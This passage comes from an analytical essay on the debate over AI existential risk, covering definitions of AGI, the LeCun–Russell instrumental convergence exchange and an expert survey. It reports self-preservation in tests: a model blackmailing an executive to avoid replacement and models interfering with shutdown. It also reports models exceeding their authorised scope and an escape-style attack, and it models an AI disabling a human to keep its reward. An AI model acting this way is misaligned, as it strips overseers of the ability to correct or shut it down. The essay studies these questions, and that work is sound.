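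This leaves the test sentence empty, because above a low threshold no system is more intelligent than another, so danger cannot increase with intelligence. Storms kill people, but not because they are more intelligent than people. Wolfram can still compare systems by their speed or by how close they are to human purposes, but calling one "more intelligent" would add nothing to those comparisons.

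For Melanie Mitchell, who argued the sceptical side in Toronto, intelligence involves understanding the world roughly as people do, including the common sense to see what a request is for. A machine with more of this understanding would be safer. If we asked it to stop climate change, it would not kill everyone who burns fuel, because it would understand why we had asked. On this view the test sentence is false, and the opposite may even be true.

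### Knowing what people value and caring about it

Mitchell's conclusion depends on whether "common sense" means knowing what people value or being motivated by it. A fraudster who phones a pensioner and pretends to be her grandson in jail knows what grandmothers care about and relies on it. Understanding them better would make him more effective at fraud and would not make his victims any safer.

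The objection defeats stories in which an AI destroys the world because it took an instruction too literally. Proponents have told many stories that sound like this, so it is fair for sceptics to answer them. But proponents mostly argue that an advanced AI would fully understand what we wanted and do something else.

A sceptic can reply that an AI might still acquire the two kinds of common sense together. Developers train a language model on human writing, from which it learns what people value, and then train it further to act on what it has learned. The fraudster had no such training. Like Pope's argument, this reply concerns premise 3, and it has to be supported with evidence about training.

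Some of that evidence is ambiguous between the two meanings. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and the newer, more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. The percentages don't show whether a model overstepped because it misread the limits or because the limits had little influence on what it did. They also come from a company testing its own product. Weeks later OpenAI abandoned the planned rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

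### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

In December 2025, two of the best-known people in AI disagreed publicly about whether general intelligence exists. Yann LeCun, who was about to leave Meta, said on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* that it doesn't, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised. He gave chess as an example, saying "we suck" at it because we don't have the memory to search through enough possible moves.

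Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, referring to the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method beats any other when we average over all possible problems equally. (Legg and Hutter's formula can still rank agents because it does not count all environments equally.) But he said that brains are approximate Turing machines, and that a system built on those lines could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and a suitable one can run any program. Hassabis also found it amazing that brains that had evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess.

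If we ban the words "general", "universal" and "intelligence", as Chalmers's test requires, LeCun's claim becomes that people are good at only a small share of possible tasks. Hassabis's becomes that a brain-like system could learn any computable task if it had unlimited time, memory and data. Both can be true, just as a cheap laptop can in principle run almost any program but is far too slow for most of the demanding ones. LeCun's objection is largely about a word. According to Particle.news' *Musk Backs Hassabis in Public Clash With LeCun Over 'General Intelligence'*, he objected to using "general" to mean "human-level" and pointed to limits on efficiency.

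The two men also differ about the future, but by Chalmers's working rule this is separate from their original dispute. If AGI arrived in 2031, LeCun could still say that it was specialised, just as people are. On the podcast LeCun called people who expect AGI in a year or two "completely delusional". A month later at Davos, Hassabis said that today's systems were "nowhere near" AGI, according to Fortune (2026), which also reported both men as saying that large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reports that by Google's 2026 developer conference, Hassabis thought AGI possible within five years, while LeCun still denied that current AI is intelligent.

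Even without the word "intelligence", the two sides still disagree about a factual question, which is how well a system tuned to one set of tasks copes with tasks far outside it. LeCun's example of chess players suggests that it copes badly, while Hassabis's example of the people who invented chess and aeroplanes suggests that it copes very well. These examples come from opposite ends of human performance, and neither man offered a way to measure the range between them.

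Whether anything is "general" in LeCun's sense hardly matters for the risk argument, because if humans are specialists, then specialists were able to take over the planet. LeCun himself describes intelligence as predicting the consequences of actions and using those predictions to plan. This is close to Legg and Hutter's sense and to what Carlsmith's second premise requires. Like Pinker, LeCun is not afraid because he thinks being intelligent does not mean wanting to dominate, and he could keep that view even if he conceded everything to Hassabis.

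### Whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI

LeCun has since proposed replacing "AGI" with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", in a paper by Goldfeder and colleagues. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence*, the paper sorts existing definitions partly by whether they concern what a system can learn or what it can do. That distinction explains much of the argument that began in September 2026.

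When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". He had also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a journalist asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring it had achieved AGI, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*.

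Most of the argument concerned one benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI system into small, unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out both the rules and the aim. Humans can solve all of them. ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses (the software around a model that manages its memory and tools). Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for preserving the model's reasoning between moves.

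Many reports compare the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own launch coverage did this too, and gives the fair comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still an enormous improvement. The standard harness is better for comparing companies, but someone worried about what AI could do should look at the best system anyone can assemble, because that is what people will run.

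With OpenAI's features switched on, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. This kind of efficiency is close to what Chollet means by intelligence, and ARC Prize had expected it to keep separating people from machines. Even so, ARC Prize wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and it had said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The benchmark's environments have fixed rules and goals, unlike much of the world.

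Other people reached different verdicts, largely because they started from different definitions of AGI. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* quotes the definition in OpenAI's charter and notes that the launch materials did not formally claim to have met it. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, interviewed several researchers, including Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* declared AGI achieved by a definition the consultancy had published a year earlier. In November, Ethan Mollick asked in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* whether a newer model from Anthropic counted as AGI.

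| Who | What "AGI" has to do | Is it here? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform humans, with high autonomy, at most economically valuable work | No formal claim |
| ARC Prize | Acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human | Not claimed |
| Agüera y Arcas | Take on an open-ended range of tasks, which language makes possible | Yes, for several years |
| Bach | Learn and reason better than people after reading far less | No |
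| Forrester | Pursue goals across domains by learning skills, collaborating and building tools | Yes, "barely competent" |
| Mollick | Match most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer | "Almost" |

Most of these people would no longer contradict each other if they stopped using the term "AGI". Agüera y Arcas can accept that language models need far more text than a person does, and Bach can accept that the models attempt almost anything. Musser similarly distinguishes breadth from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were broad but barely articulate. Someone who confuses the two can deny that a broad system is AGI because it isn't brilliant.

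Some open questions about Astra don't depend on definitions. One is how much paid work it can do without supervision. Business Standard reports that it scored 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one that requires automating a whole workflow, which suggests that it is still some way from meeting OpenAI's own definition. Another is whether skill at learning closed games carries over to open-ended situations. ARC-AGI-3 was not designed to test this.

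Higher scores alone won't end the argument. By late November ARC Prize's *Results* listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at more than 97% on ARC-AGI-3. That month an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, made with the company's model Claude. Elon Musk said superintelligence had arrived. LeCun answered that machines still could not drive as well as a 17-year-old with 20 hours of practice, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*. Musk was judging machines by what one had done, while LeCun was judging them by how much practice they need. Someone on X pointed out that the teenager had also had 17 years of training, which raises the question of what counts as practice.

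### "Able to outmanoeuvre us"

Proponents often reply that none of this matters, because the risk argument depends only on machines being able to outmanoeuvre us, whatever we call that ability. A commenter on the forum post *Don't expect AGI anytime soon* challenged its author to name, without using the word "intelligence", a specific capability that machines would need for a takeover and that might well exist in 500 years but certainly not by 2043. The author replied, correctly, that semantics is about meaning and so is not insubstantial, but this reply didn't name a capability.

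I think the proponents are right that the argument can be stated without the word "intelligence", and that they should state it that way more often. But sceptics can reasonably reply that outmanoeuvring humanity would take persuasion, hacking, engineering, secrecy and the management of long projects in the physical world, and that progress in one of these need not bring progress in the rest. The phrase "able to outmanoeuvre us" makes them sound like a single ability that a machine could have more and more of.

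Astra's results give this answer some support. The Next Web reports that in independent tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, Astra made up far fewer facts than its predecessor and did better at long knowledge-work tasks. But it did worse than its predecessor on a benchmark of economically valuable tasks, at scientific programming and at reasoning over long texts. Mollick calls such uneven performance "jagged".

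More ability may also stop helping at some point. A superintelligence would beat a careful ten-year-old at chess every time, but it could only draw at noughts and crosses, where perfect play by both sides always ends in a draw. Politics and war surely leave more room for skill, but nobody knows how much more, and they also contain surprises that no amount of skill can foresee. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a stranger hands you a $10 note each time you say "yes", until the thirteenth round, when saying it gets you shot. "Yes" is still clearly the intelligent answer in that round, because twelve rounds of experimenting have shown that it earns you $10.

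Proponents can accept most of this. The abilities on Carlsmith's list need not come from a single underlying ability. A company can train a system in each of them separately, and an AI that is weak at one task can use other programs or hire people to do it. A machine also doesn't have to foresee everything to beat opponents who can't either. But proponents do need enough of these abilities to reach a high level at around the same time, before people have learned to defend themselves against each one. There is some support for this in humans, since people who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others. But all those people have the same kind of brain, and a machine that can prove theorems may still be a poor driver.

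## Different meanings of goals and wanting

Ability alone does not make a machine dangerous, so proponents also need premise 2, that the machine will act as if it pursues goals, and premise 4, that gaining power helps achieve many goals. Debaters use "goal" in at least four senses. Suppose a program has learned chess by playing against itself, and a spectator says that it wants to protect its queen.

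| Sense of "goal" | In the chess program | Is the remark true? |
|---|---|---|
| Felt desire, such as hunger or fear | None, as far as anyone knows | No |
| Written objective: what the designer asks for | Win at chess | No, the designer asked only for wins |
| Training reward: the score that guides learning | 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss | No, losing the queen costs nothing in itself |
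| Pattern in behaviour: an aim that makes the system predictable | Keep the queen unless giving it up helps to win | Yes, nearly always |

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for describing a system by such a pattern. This is the explanation by purpose that Yudkowsky and Wolfram discussed. You assume that the system has certain aims and information, work out what it would be sensible for it to do, and predict that it will do that. If you attack a chess program's queen with a bishop, you can expect the program to move the queen or to block or capture the bishop, and you will usually be right. Dennett quoted a programmer's complaint that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". Nothing in the code corresponded to that thought, but opponents could still use the complaint to predict how the program would play.

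Keeping the queen is also a small example of instrumental convergence. The program keeps its queen without being told to value it, because a queen is useful in almost any plan for winning, and gives it away if that forces checkmate. Proponents who say that an advanced AI would "want" to stay switched on mostly mean wanting of this kind. Talking Points Memo's *An Important Note on Silicon Valley AI Models (LLMs)* quotes a note in which Bengio explains that such human-sounding wording is shorthand.

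The written objective and the training reward can also differ. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun describes a common way of training language models in which the model produces many answers, people rate them, and the system adjusts itself to favour the ones they rated highly. A company may want accurate answers, but this procedure rewards answers that the raters liked. A model that learned to flatter would earn a high reward but fail the company's objective.

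The reward also doesn't determine what pattern the system will show after training, as Yudkowsky explained to Wolfram. Alex Turner, an AI researcher, makes a similar point in a note he later added to his *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*. He says it is a misconception to treat a reward as the system's goal, and that in many cases it works more like a setting for how strongly each example changes the system. He admits that his own review makes this mistake.

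### The coffee robot

Sceptics often accuse proponents of anthropomorphism, which means reading human psychology into machines. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, Pinker traces the fear of a robot uprising partly to "a Nietzschean will to power". The objection is a good answer to anyone who expects an AI to feel ambition or dread, but not to someone who is describing a pattern in behaviour, which requires no feelings.

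The two sides had this argument in writing in September 2019, starting with *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a Scientific American article by the neuroscientist Tony Zador and LeCun. They argued that animals have a survival instinct because natural selection gave them one. AI did not go through natural selection, they said, so it doesn't need that instinct, and its intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. They thought the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, and pointed out that female orangutans don't seek dominance.

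Turner objects that even if natural selection produces a survival instinct, other things might too. Stuart Russell, the co-author of a leading AI textbook, thought he had identified another source. He had already told *Vanity Fair* that LeCun's view was "simply and mathematically false", and LeCun felt Russell was calling him stupid.

When LeCun posted the article on Facebook, Russell, Bengio and others replied. The text survives in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell described a toy world in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human in this world might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell gave no numbers, but they are easy to supply. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 1% chance that the human will switch the robot off before it arrives:

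```
ignore the human:            0.99 × 1 = 0.99
switch off the human first:  1.00 × 1 = 1.00
```

The best plan is to press the button, and this holds for any chance above zero as long as pressing it has no downside. The task alone is enough to lead the robot to this plan, without hatred, love of power or a survival instinct.

LeCun gave five replies:

1. Once the coffee has arrived, the robot's reason to preserve itself disappears.
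2. Only a very stupid designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
3. Designers would include a way of adding safeguards later.
4. Any machine is vulnerable to physical attack.
5. A second machine, built only to stop the first, would win because specialised machines beat general ones.

None of these replies contradicts the claim that the robot would have a reason to protect itself while fetching the coffee, and the first is more or less a concession. LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people were brilliant enough to build superintelligence and foolish enough to omit the safeguards. In the article, he had presented a survival instinct as something machines would lack unless someone built it in. When Russell pressed him, he instead argued that people could contain whatever tendencies arose. This moved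 his argument from premise 4 to premises 3 and 5.

Both replies about safeguards have some merit. If disabling a human carries a penalty of 0.5, that plan is worth only 0.50, while ignoring the human is worth 0.99, so the robot ignores the human. Zador got a similar result from the risk of retaliation. If there is a 10% chance that people destroy the robot for disabling someone, the plan is worth 0.90, which is still less than 0.99. Russell's result therefore holds in the world he described, but small changes to that world can easily reverse it.

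But Zador observed that an all-powerful robot could survive in other ways, such as by putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. This harms nobody and is worth the full 1.00, so the penalty for harming people doesn't prevent it. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. The designer could add a penalty for force fields, and then another for hiding from the human. Richard Mallah, another participant, said there are too many such caveats to add by hand.

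LeCun's first reply works well for the coffee task, which is short and has a clear end. It works less well for another example from the same thread, an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market. That task never ends, so the AI always has a reason to stay switched on.

LeCun also argued that such subgoals are much weaker than built-in drives, because otherwise solitary animals such as orangutans would try to dominate each other. This is his most direct answer to Russell, but the example is weak. An orangutan that lives alone has little to gain from dominating others, so even if Russell is right, we shouldn't expect it to try. Subgoals can also be strong, since people spend forty years earning money even though evolution never gave them a drive for it.

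### What was left once the drives were out of the way

Bengio summarised the exchange as it went along and concluded that the disagreement was ultimately about whether people can handle the misalignment of values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of success, but that Russell might not be.

They then disagreed about Facebook, LeCun's employer, which he said had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof of his point, since a company full of clever people had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions. LeCun found it unremarkable because people had noticed the bad effects and corrected them, as they do with laws and contracts. Both descriptions are accurate. Designers do choose bad objectives, and they can replace them, at least when the system can't prevent the change.

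Late in the debate, LeCun suggested they might agree that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, and that people must therefore be able to update a machine's objectives and must do so whenever bad effects appear. He suspected that they disagreed only about the risk of accidentally building a machine that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and had a bad objective that people could not change. That risk is a much better subject for debate than whether machines have instincts.

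Russell's argument also implies that a robot that scores plans by its present objective has a reason to prevent people from changing that objective, just as it has a reason to prevent them from switching it off. If someone reprograms a coffee-fetching robot to make tea, it won't fetch the coffee. Bengio came close to saying this when he worried about an AI clever enough to foil our attempts to set its objectives. LeCun answered that people could build an equally powerful AI to set them. That might work, but people would still have to get the second AI's objective right.

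Turner called the debate "really, really confused". He thinks the participants should have discussed how likely it is that seeking power is a machine's best plan, given the world and the goals it might have. Russell had found one toy world where it was, and Zador guessed that cases where killing everyone is the best plan are vanishingly rare, but neither tried to count the cases.

A simple count illustrates Turner's point. Suppose a robot can reach only one outcome if someone switches it off, but can choose among three others if it stays on. If we assign values to the four outcomes at random, the switched-off outcome will be the best a quarter of the time, so the robot does better by staying on under three-quarters of possible goals. If staying on lets it choose among 99 outcomes, that share rises to 99%. This is a strong argument about random goals, but a developer might well choose the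 goal "obey the off switch", which belongs to the remaining 1%.

Turner also distinguishes between the best plan for a given goal and the behaviour a system learns in training. Russell's calculation concerns the best plan. LeCun remarked in the thread that AI systems at the time learned in advance and then carried out their task "with no regards to the objective". He meant this as reassurance, because a system that ignores its objective won't invent new ways of reaching it. His remark is also close to Turner's warning about rewards, and it doesn't settle what such a system will do in a new situation.

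### Where the charge of anthropomorphism still works

The strongest version of the sceptics' objection concerns new situations. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* accepts that it helps to describe a chess program as wanting to win. But no chess engine resists being switched off just before it delivers checkmate, even though, in the essay's words, "you can't checkmate if you're unplugged".

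A program that plays a board game can be described as trying to win, or as picking the moves that lead to the best positions on the board. Both descriptions fit every game the program has ever played, so no number of games can show which is better. They lead to different predictions only when someone tries to unplug the program. If it were trying to win, we might expect it to resist, but it does nothing because its calculations cover only the board. We know this from how the program works, not from watching it play.

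Predictions from an "as if" description therefore need separate support in each new kind of situation. They have it in Russell's toy world because he put the off switch and the button into the robot's calculations himself. Proponents need to give reasons to think that a real AI would also represent its own off switch, plan with that knowledge, and keep steering towards the same outcomes from one situation to the next. A system that manages long projects in the physical world would probably have to do the first two, but the third is harder to establish.

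The essay argues that the goals of AI systems should always be conditional and limited in time, so that a system pursues them only while it is running and always subject to further instructions. It suggests a clause that sets the reward to zero if the system resists. It also argues from the proponents' own orthogonality thesis that if intelligence can go with any goal, it can also go with no overarching goal, so we can imagine a mind that understands everything without striving for anything.

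A sceptic may point out that we can imagine a goal with a clause about accepting shutdown. But that clause would be part of a written objective or a training reward, and the argument is about the pattern in the system's behaviour. Training a system to accept shutdown gives it practice only in the situations that came up in training. A sceptic who assumes that the system will adopt the clause makes the same mistake as proponents who assume that a machine will pursue whatever reward its makers used.

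Both sides can cite tests on language models as evidence. In one test, the model Claude played an email agent at a fictional company. It discovered that an executive who planned to replace it was having an affair, and it threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the replacement. One essay calls this role-play, arguing that the scenario strongly invited blackmail and that the model continued the story as the human writers it had learned from would have done.

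A reader of the essay replied by citing a different test, in which some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. This result is hard to reconcile with the essay's claim that current language models are "completely indifferent" to being shut down. The author answered, in the discussion on Human Progress, that the same models comply perfectly when the wording or framing changes, which suggests a brittle habit rather than a stable drive.

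That is a good reply to anyone who thinks the models have a fixed wish to live. But a model that plays a villain while it has access to your bank account can do as much damage as a real villain, and the essay agrees that this is reason enough not to give today's agents such access. Whether the behaviour comes from role-play or planning matters more for predicting what future systems will do. Role-play should disappear once testers remove the dramatic cues, while behaviour that comes from planning should survive changes of wording and increase as the systems get better at planning.

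Bengio reports in *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI* that researchers see more deception and self-preservation as AI systems get better at reasoning and planning. This fits the planning explanation, but it doesn't rule out role-playing, because a more capable model is also better at playing a role. To distinguish the two, tests would have to vary the model's capability and the scenario's cues separately.

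### Tools and agents in Field's survey

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) looked for the beliefs behind experts' disagreement. Field emailed 1,090 people who work on AI or study it at postgraduate level, and 111 (about 10%) responded. The published career percentages are consistent with 86 answers, about eight of them from safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship where Field did the project.

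Field found that opinions formed two clusters, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. In the first, people who think future AIs will have no goals of their own also tend to think that the risks are overstated and that we can always switch off a misbehaving AI. In the second, people who expect self-preservation drives to emerge also tend to think that researchers should worry about catastrophe. Plenty of respondents could still hold a mixture of both views. Overall, 37% agreed that future AIs will be "tools without their own goals or drives", and 51% agreed that self-preservation and control drives will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs.

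The survey did not define "goals" or "drives". A respondent who took these words to mean felt desires could agree that AIs will never have any and still expect AIs to act to keep themselves running. One respondent said the top misconception was that AGI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies", which suggests that some respondents did have feelings in mind.

The averages for each group, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), are more revealing than the totals:

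| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The groups hardly differ on whether self-preservation drives will emerge, but they differ far more on whether people could switch the AI off. LeCun and Russell also ended up disagreeing about this. With so few safety researchers, the figures are only suggestive, but they don't support the idea that sceptics are mainly people who can't imagine a machine protecting itself.

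The word "tool" is as ambiguous as "goal". In the conversation with Manyika, LeCun predicts that AI will be "a tool for a long time" in science. He then compares it to a staff of research assistants, possibly smarter than the scientist, who go off to work on a problem and return when they have found something interesting. He is confident that "we will still be their boss".

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, would call such a system an agent. He told the podcast *Clearer Thinking* in July 2025 that most people picture AI as a tool that does what they tell it. He worries about autonomy, meaning that a system keeps acting without human input, whether or not it feels anything. Users can correct a tool because it has to come back often for instructions, but they have little chance to correct an agent that works fifty times faster than a person and rarely comes back. LeCun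 and Aguirre could agree about what such an assistant would do and still disagree about whether its user would stay in control. After a summer of incidents involving runaway agents, LeCun still had "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

### Does ignorance make people sceptical?

Field also asked the experts how well they knew certain terms, but the paper reports the results for instrumental convergence inconsistently. According to the abstract, only 21% "had heard of" it. In the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The rest knew at least a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of it. The abstract therefore makes the experts seem much less familiar with the term than they were.

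People who knew the term were less likely to think the risks are overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Of those who knew the term well or fairly well, 29% still thought future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the others.

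Even a strong correlation would not show that ignorance causes scepticism. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so their concern may come before their knowledge. A safety fellowship also attracts worried people and teaches them the vocabulary, which would produce a correlation even if learning it changed nobody's mind. And people interested in safety may have been more willing to answer the survey, as Field acknowledges.

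The survey also tested whether learning the arguments makes people worry. Field randomly assigned each respondent a short passage to read, either one of three warnings about technology or a news article that did not mention existential risk, and asked for their opinions again afterwards. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people completed this stage, about 22 per passage, and none of them read for more than a few minutes, so the experiment can't settle the question either way.

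Knowing a term is also different from knowing the idea. More than half of the respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge, although most barely knew the name for the argument. LeCun, however, could state Russell's argument in two sentences and still rejected its conclusion. If a correlation were enough to support Field's suggestion, sceptics could equally argue that worry about AI comes from not knowing how it works, because the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning than the others did.

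## Current systems and future systems

Field asked respondents whether "future AIs" would be tools without goals, but didn't specify how far into the future to look. Someone picturing next year's chatbots and someone picturing a superintelligence could give opposite answers and still agree about both kinds of system. Public debates have the same problem when a proponent talks about systems that nobody has built and a sceptic answers with the faults of those already in use.

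### "If anyone builds it"

The best-known version of the proponents' claim is the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is a causal premise, meaning a claim about what leads to what, and it leaves open whether anyone will build a superintelligence. A forecast, meaning a claim about what will happen, needs an estimate of that as well:

```
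P(catastrophe from superintelligence)
    = P(someone builds it) × P(catastrophe if someone builds it)
```

Suppose two people both think that a superintelligence would have a 50% chance of ruining humanity. One gives a 60% chance that somebody will build it by 2050 and the other gives 4%, so they put the risk of ruin from a superintelligence built by then at 30% and 2%. They sound like a proponent and a sceptic, even though they agree about how dangerous a superintelligence would be. A list of chatbots' silly mistakes might lower the first person's 60%, but it gives neither of them much reason to change the 50%.

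The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot build such a machine. Nobody knows how, he writes, and if it is possible at all, it will take many more inventions, because making language models bigger won't be nearly enough. He was answering Anthropic employees whose warnings gave timeframes. Coxon had spoken of the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%, as Marcus (2026) reports in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. Newport's objection is a fair answer to both men, since their warnings depend on the companies building such a machine within those timeframes. But it doesn't affect the conditional claim in the book's title.

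Debaters sometimes switch between current and future systems within a few sentences. Robbins, writing as Ayn Rand, says Alexander fears that "the machine" is smarter than humans, and replies that "this machine perceives nothing" and cannot form concepts. Alexander mainly worries about GPT-6's successors, so even if the reply is true of GPT-6, he could accept it and stay worried.

Marcus shows how a sceptic can answer the conditional claim directly. He doubts that machines will try to take over any time soon, but he grants that superintelligence will "presumably" come eventually. He asks how a machine with both the motive and the intelligence would kill every human being. He says he has never seen a proponent answer this with any sophistication, and he finds the extinction scenario in Yudkowsky and Soares's book unconvincing. This is an objection to premise 5, and proponents can't answer it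 by pointing to higher benchmark scores.

Estimates of when powerful AI will arrive still matter for deciding what to do now. Second Thoughts' *What Are the Real Questions in AI?* suggests that opponents of regulation generally expect AI not to be that big a deal, while supporters expect it to have a massive impact soon, so the two are "talking about different things". It cites the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who in 2023 gave a 15% chance that by 2030 an AI would be capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures all of the sun's energy. Two months earlier, the economist Tyler Cowen had guessed that AI would add between a quarter and half a percentage point to annual growth in the United States. Someone who expects an effect of that size would find a policy designed for Christiano's scenario absurd.

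### From one result to superintelligence

Proponents make the opposite mistake when they treat an incident from this year as proof about machines that don't exist yet. Casey Newton, a journalist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, discusses the July attack on Hugging Face in his Platformer column *A big week for AI denialism*. He gives good reasons for taking the attack seriously, but then predicts that models capable of such an escape will soon have far greater abilities. The attack is evidence that models can break out, but one incident can't establish the pace of progress, which determines how soon they will gain those abilities.

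In November 2026 Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and warned that people could lose control of it. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* took this as an implicit reaction to the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had yet verified. Even a correct proof would mainly be evidence about AI's ability in mathematics, where a system can practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. Wang was warning about a machine 1,000 times more capable than humans in every field, including fields where checking an answer takes years. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* objects more generally that exceptional results on particular tasks don't settle whether a system is superintelligent. It also asks how much of the credit belongs to the model and how much to the engineers, data centres and human reviewers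 behind it.

Alexander is more careful because he argues from a series of systems. He says that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will pass human intelligence. He cites research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI systems' benchmark scores. He accepts that progress will eventually level off but says nobody has a compelling argument for where, and certainly not for a limit just below human level.

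Alexander's argument is a good reply to anyone who claims that progress must stop about here. But if we don't know where the ceiling is, we also can't assume that the trend will continue for long. Imagine parents who know nothing about human growth and have a twelve-year-old who is 150 cm tall and has been growing 6 cm a year. They have no reason to put the ceiling at any particular height. They could reasonably expect the child to be taller next year, but if they extended the trend to age 37, they would wrongly predict a three-metre adult. However, Alexander only needs the ceiling to be somewhere above human ability, and it would be an odd coincidence if machines and brains had the same limit.

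### What present systems can show

Measurements of current systems can show a trend. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent figures by up to 20%. In May 2026 it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its test tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

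A working month is about 167 hours, which is nearly three and a half doublings from 16 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, as Anthropic estimated in June 2026, models would reach month-long tasks in about 14 months. If it doubles every seven months, METR's figure for 2019 to 2025, they would need about two years. Both estimates hold only if the trend continues and real projects resemble METR's tasks, and even then the models would fail at month-long tasks half the time. The trend also supports only premise 1, since a system that can work for a month could still be obedient.

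Current systems can also reveal mechanisms that should persist in more capable ones, although people disagree about which ones. Andrew Brown, in *Screaming in a windowless van*, reports an argument that the paperclip maximizer belongs to an earlier kind of AI. Before language models, the leading systems learned by reinforcement, trying actions many times and keeping those that brought a reward. Such systems could develop something like wants, but they worked well only in small worlds such as video games and Go. If today's AI works differently, a fear based on those systems may not apply to it.

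The weakness of this argument is that developers now use reinforcement learning on language models too, rewarding them for completing tasks such as fixing software. If developers reward results and can't inspect every method, some systems will learn methods that nobody wanted. There is no obvious reason for this to stop as models improve, because more capable models can find more ways to reach a result. But this is only a reason to expect unwanted behaviour, not a disaster. Developers can also reduce the behaviour. For example, GPT-6 Astra did better than its less capable predecessor in OpenAI's test of whether models exceed their authorised scope.

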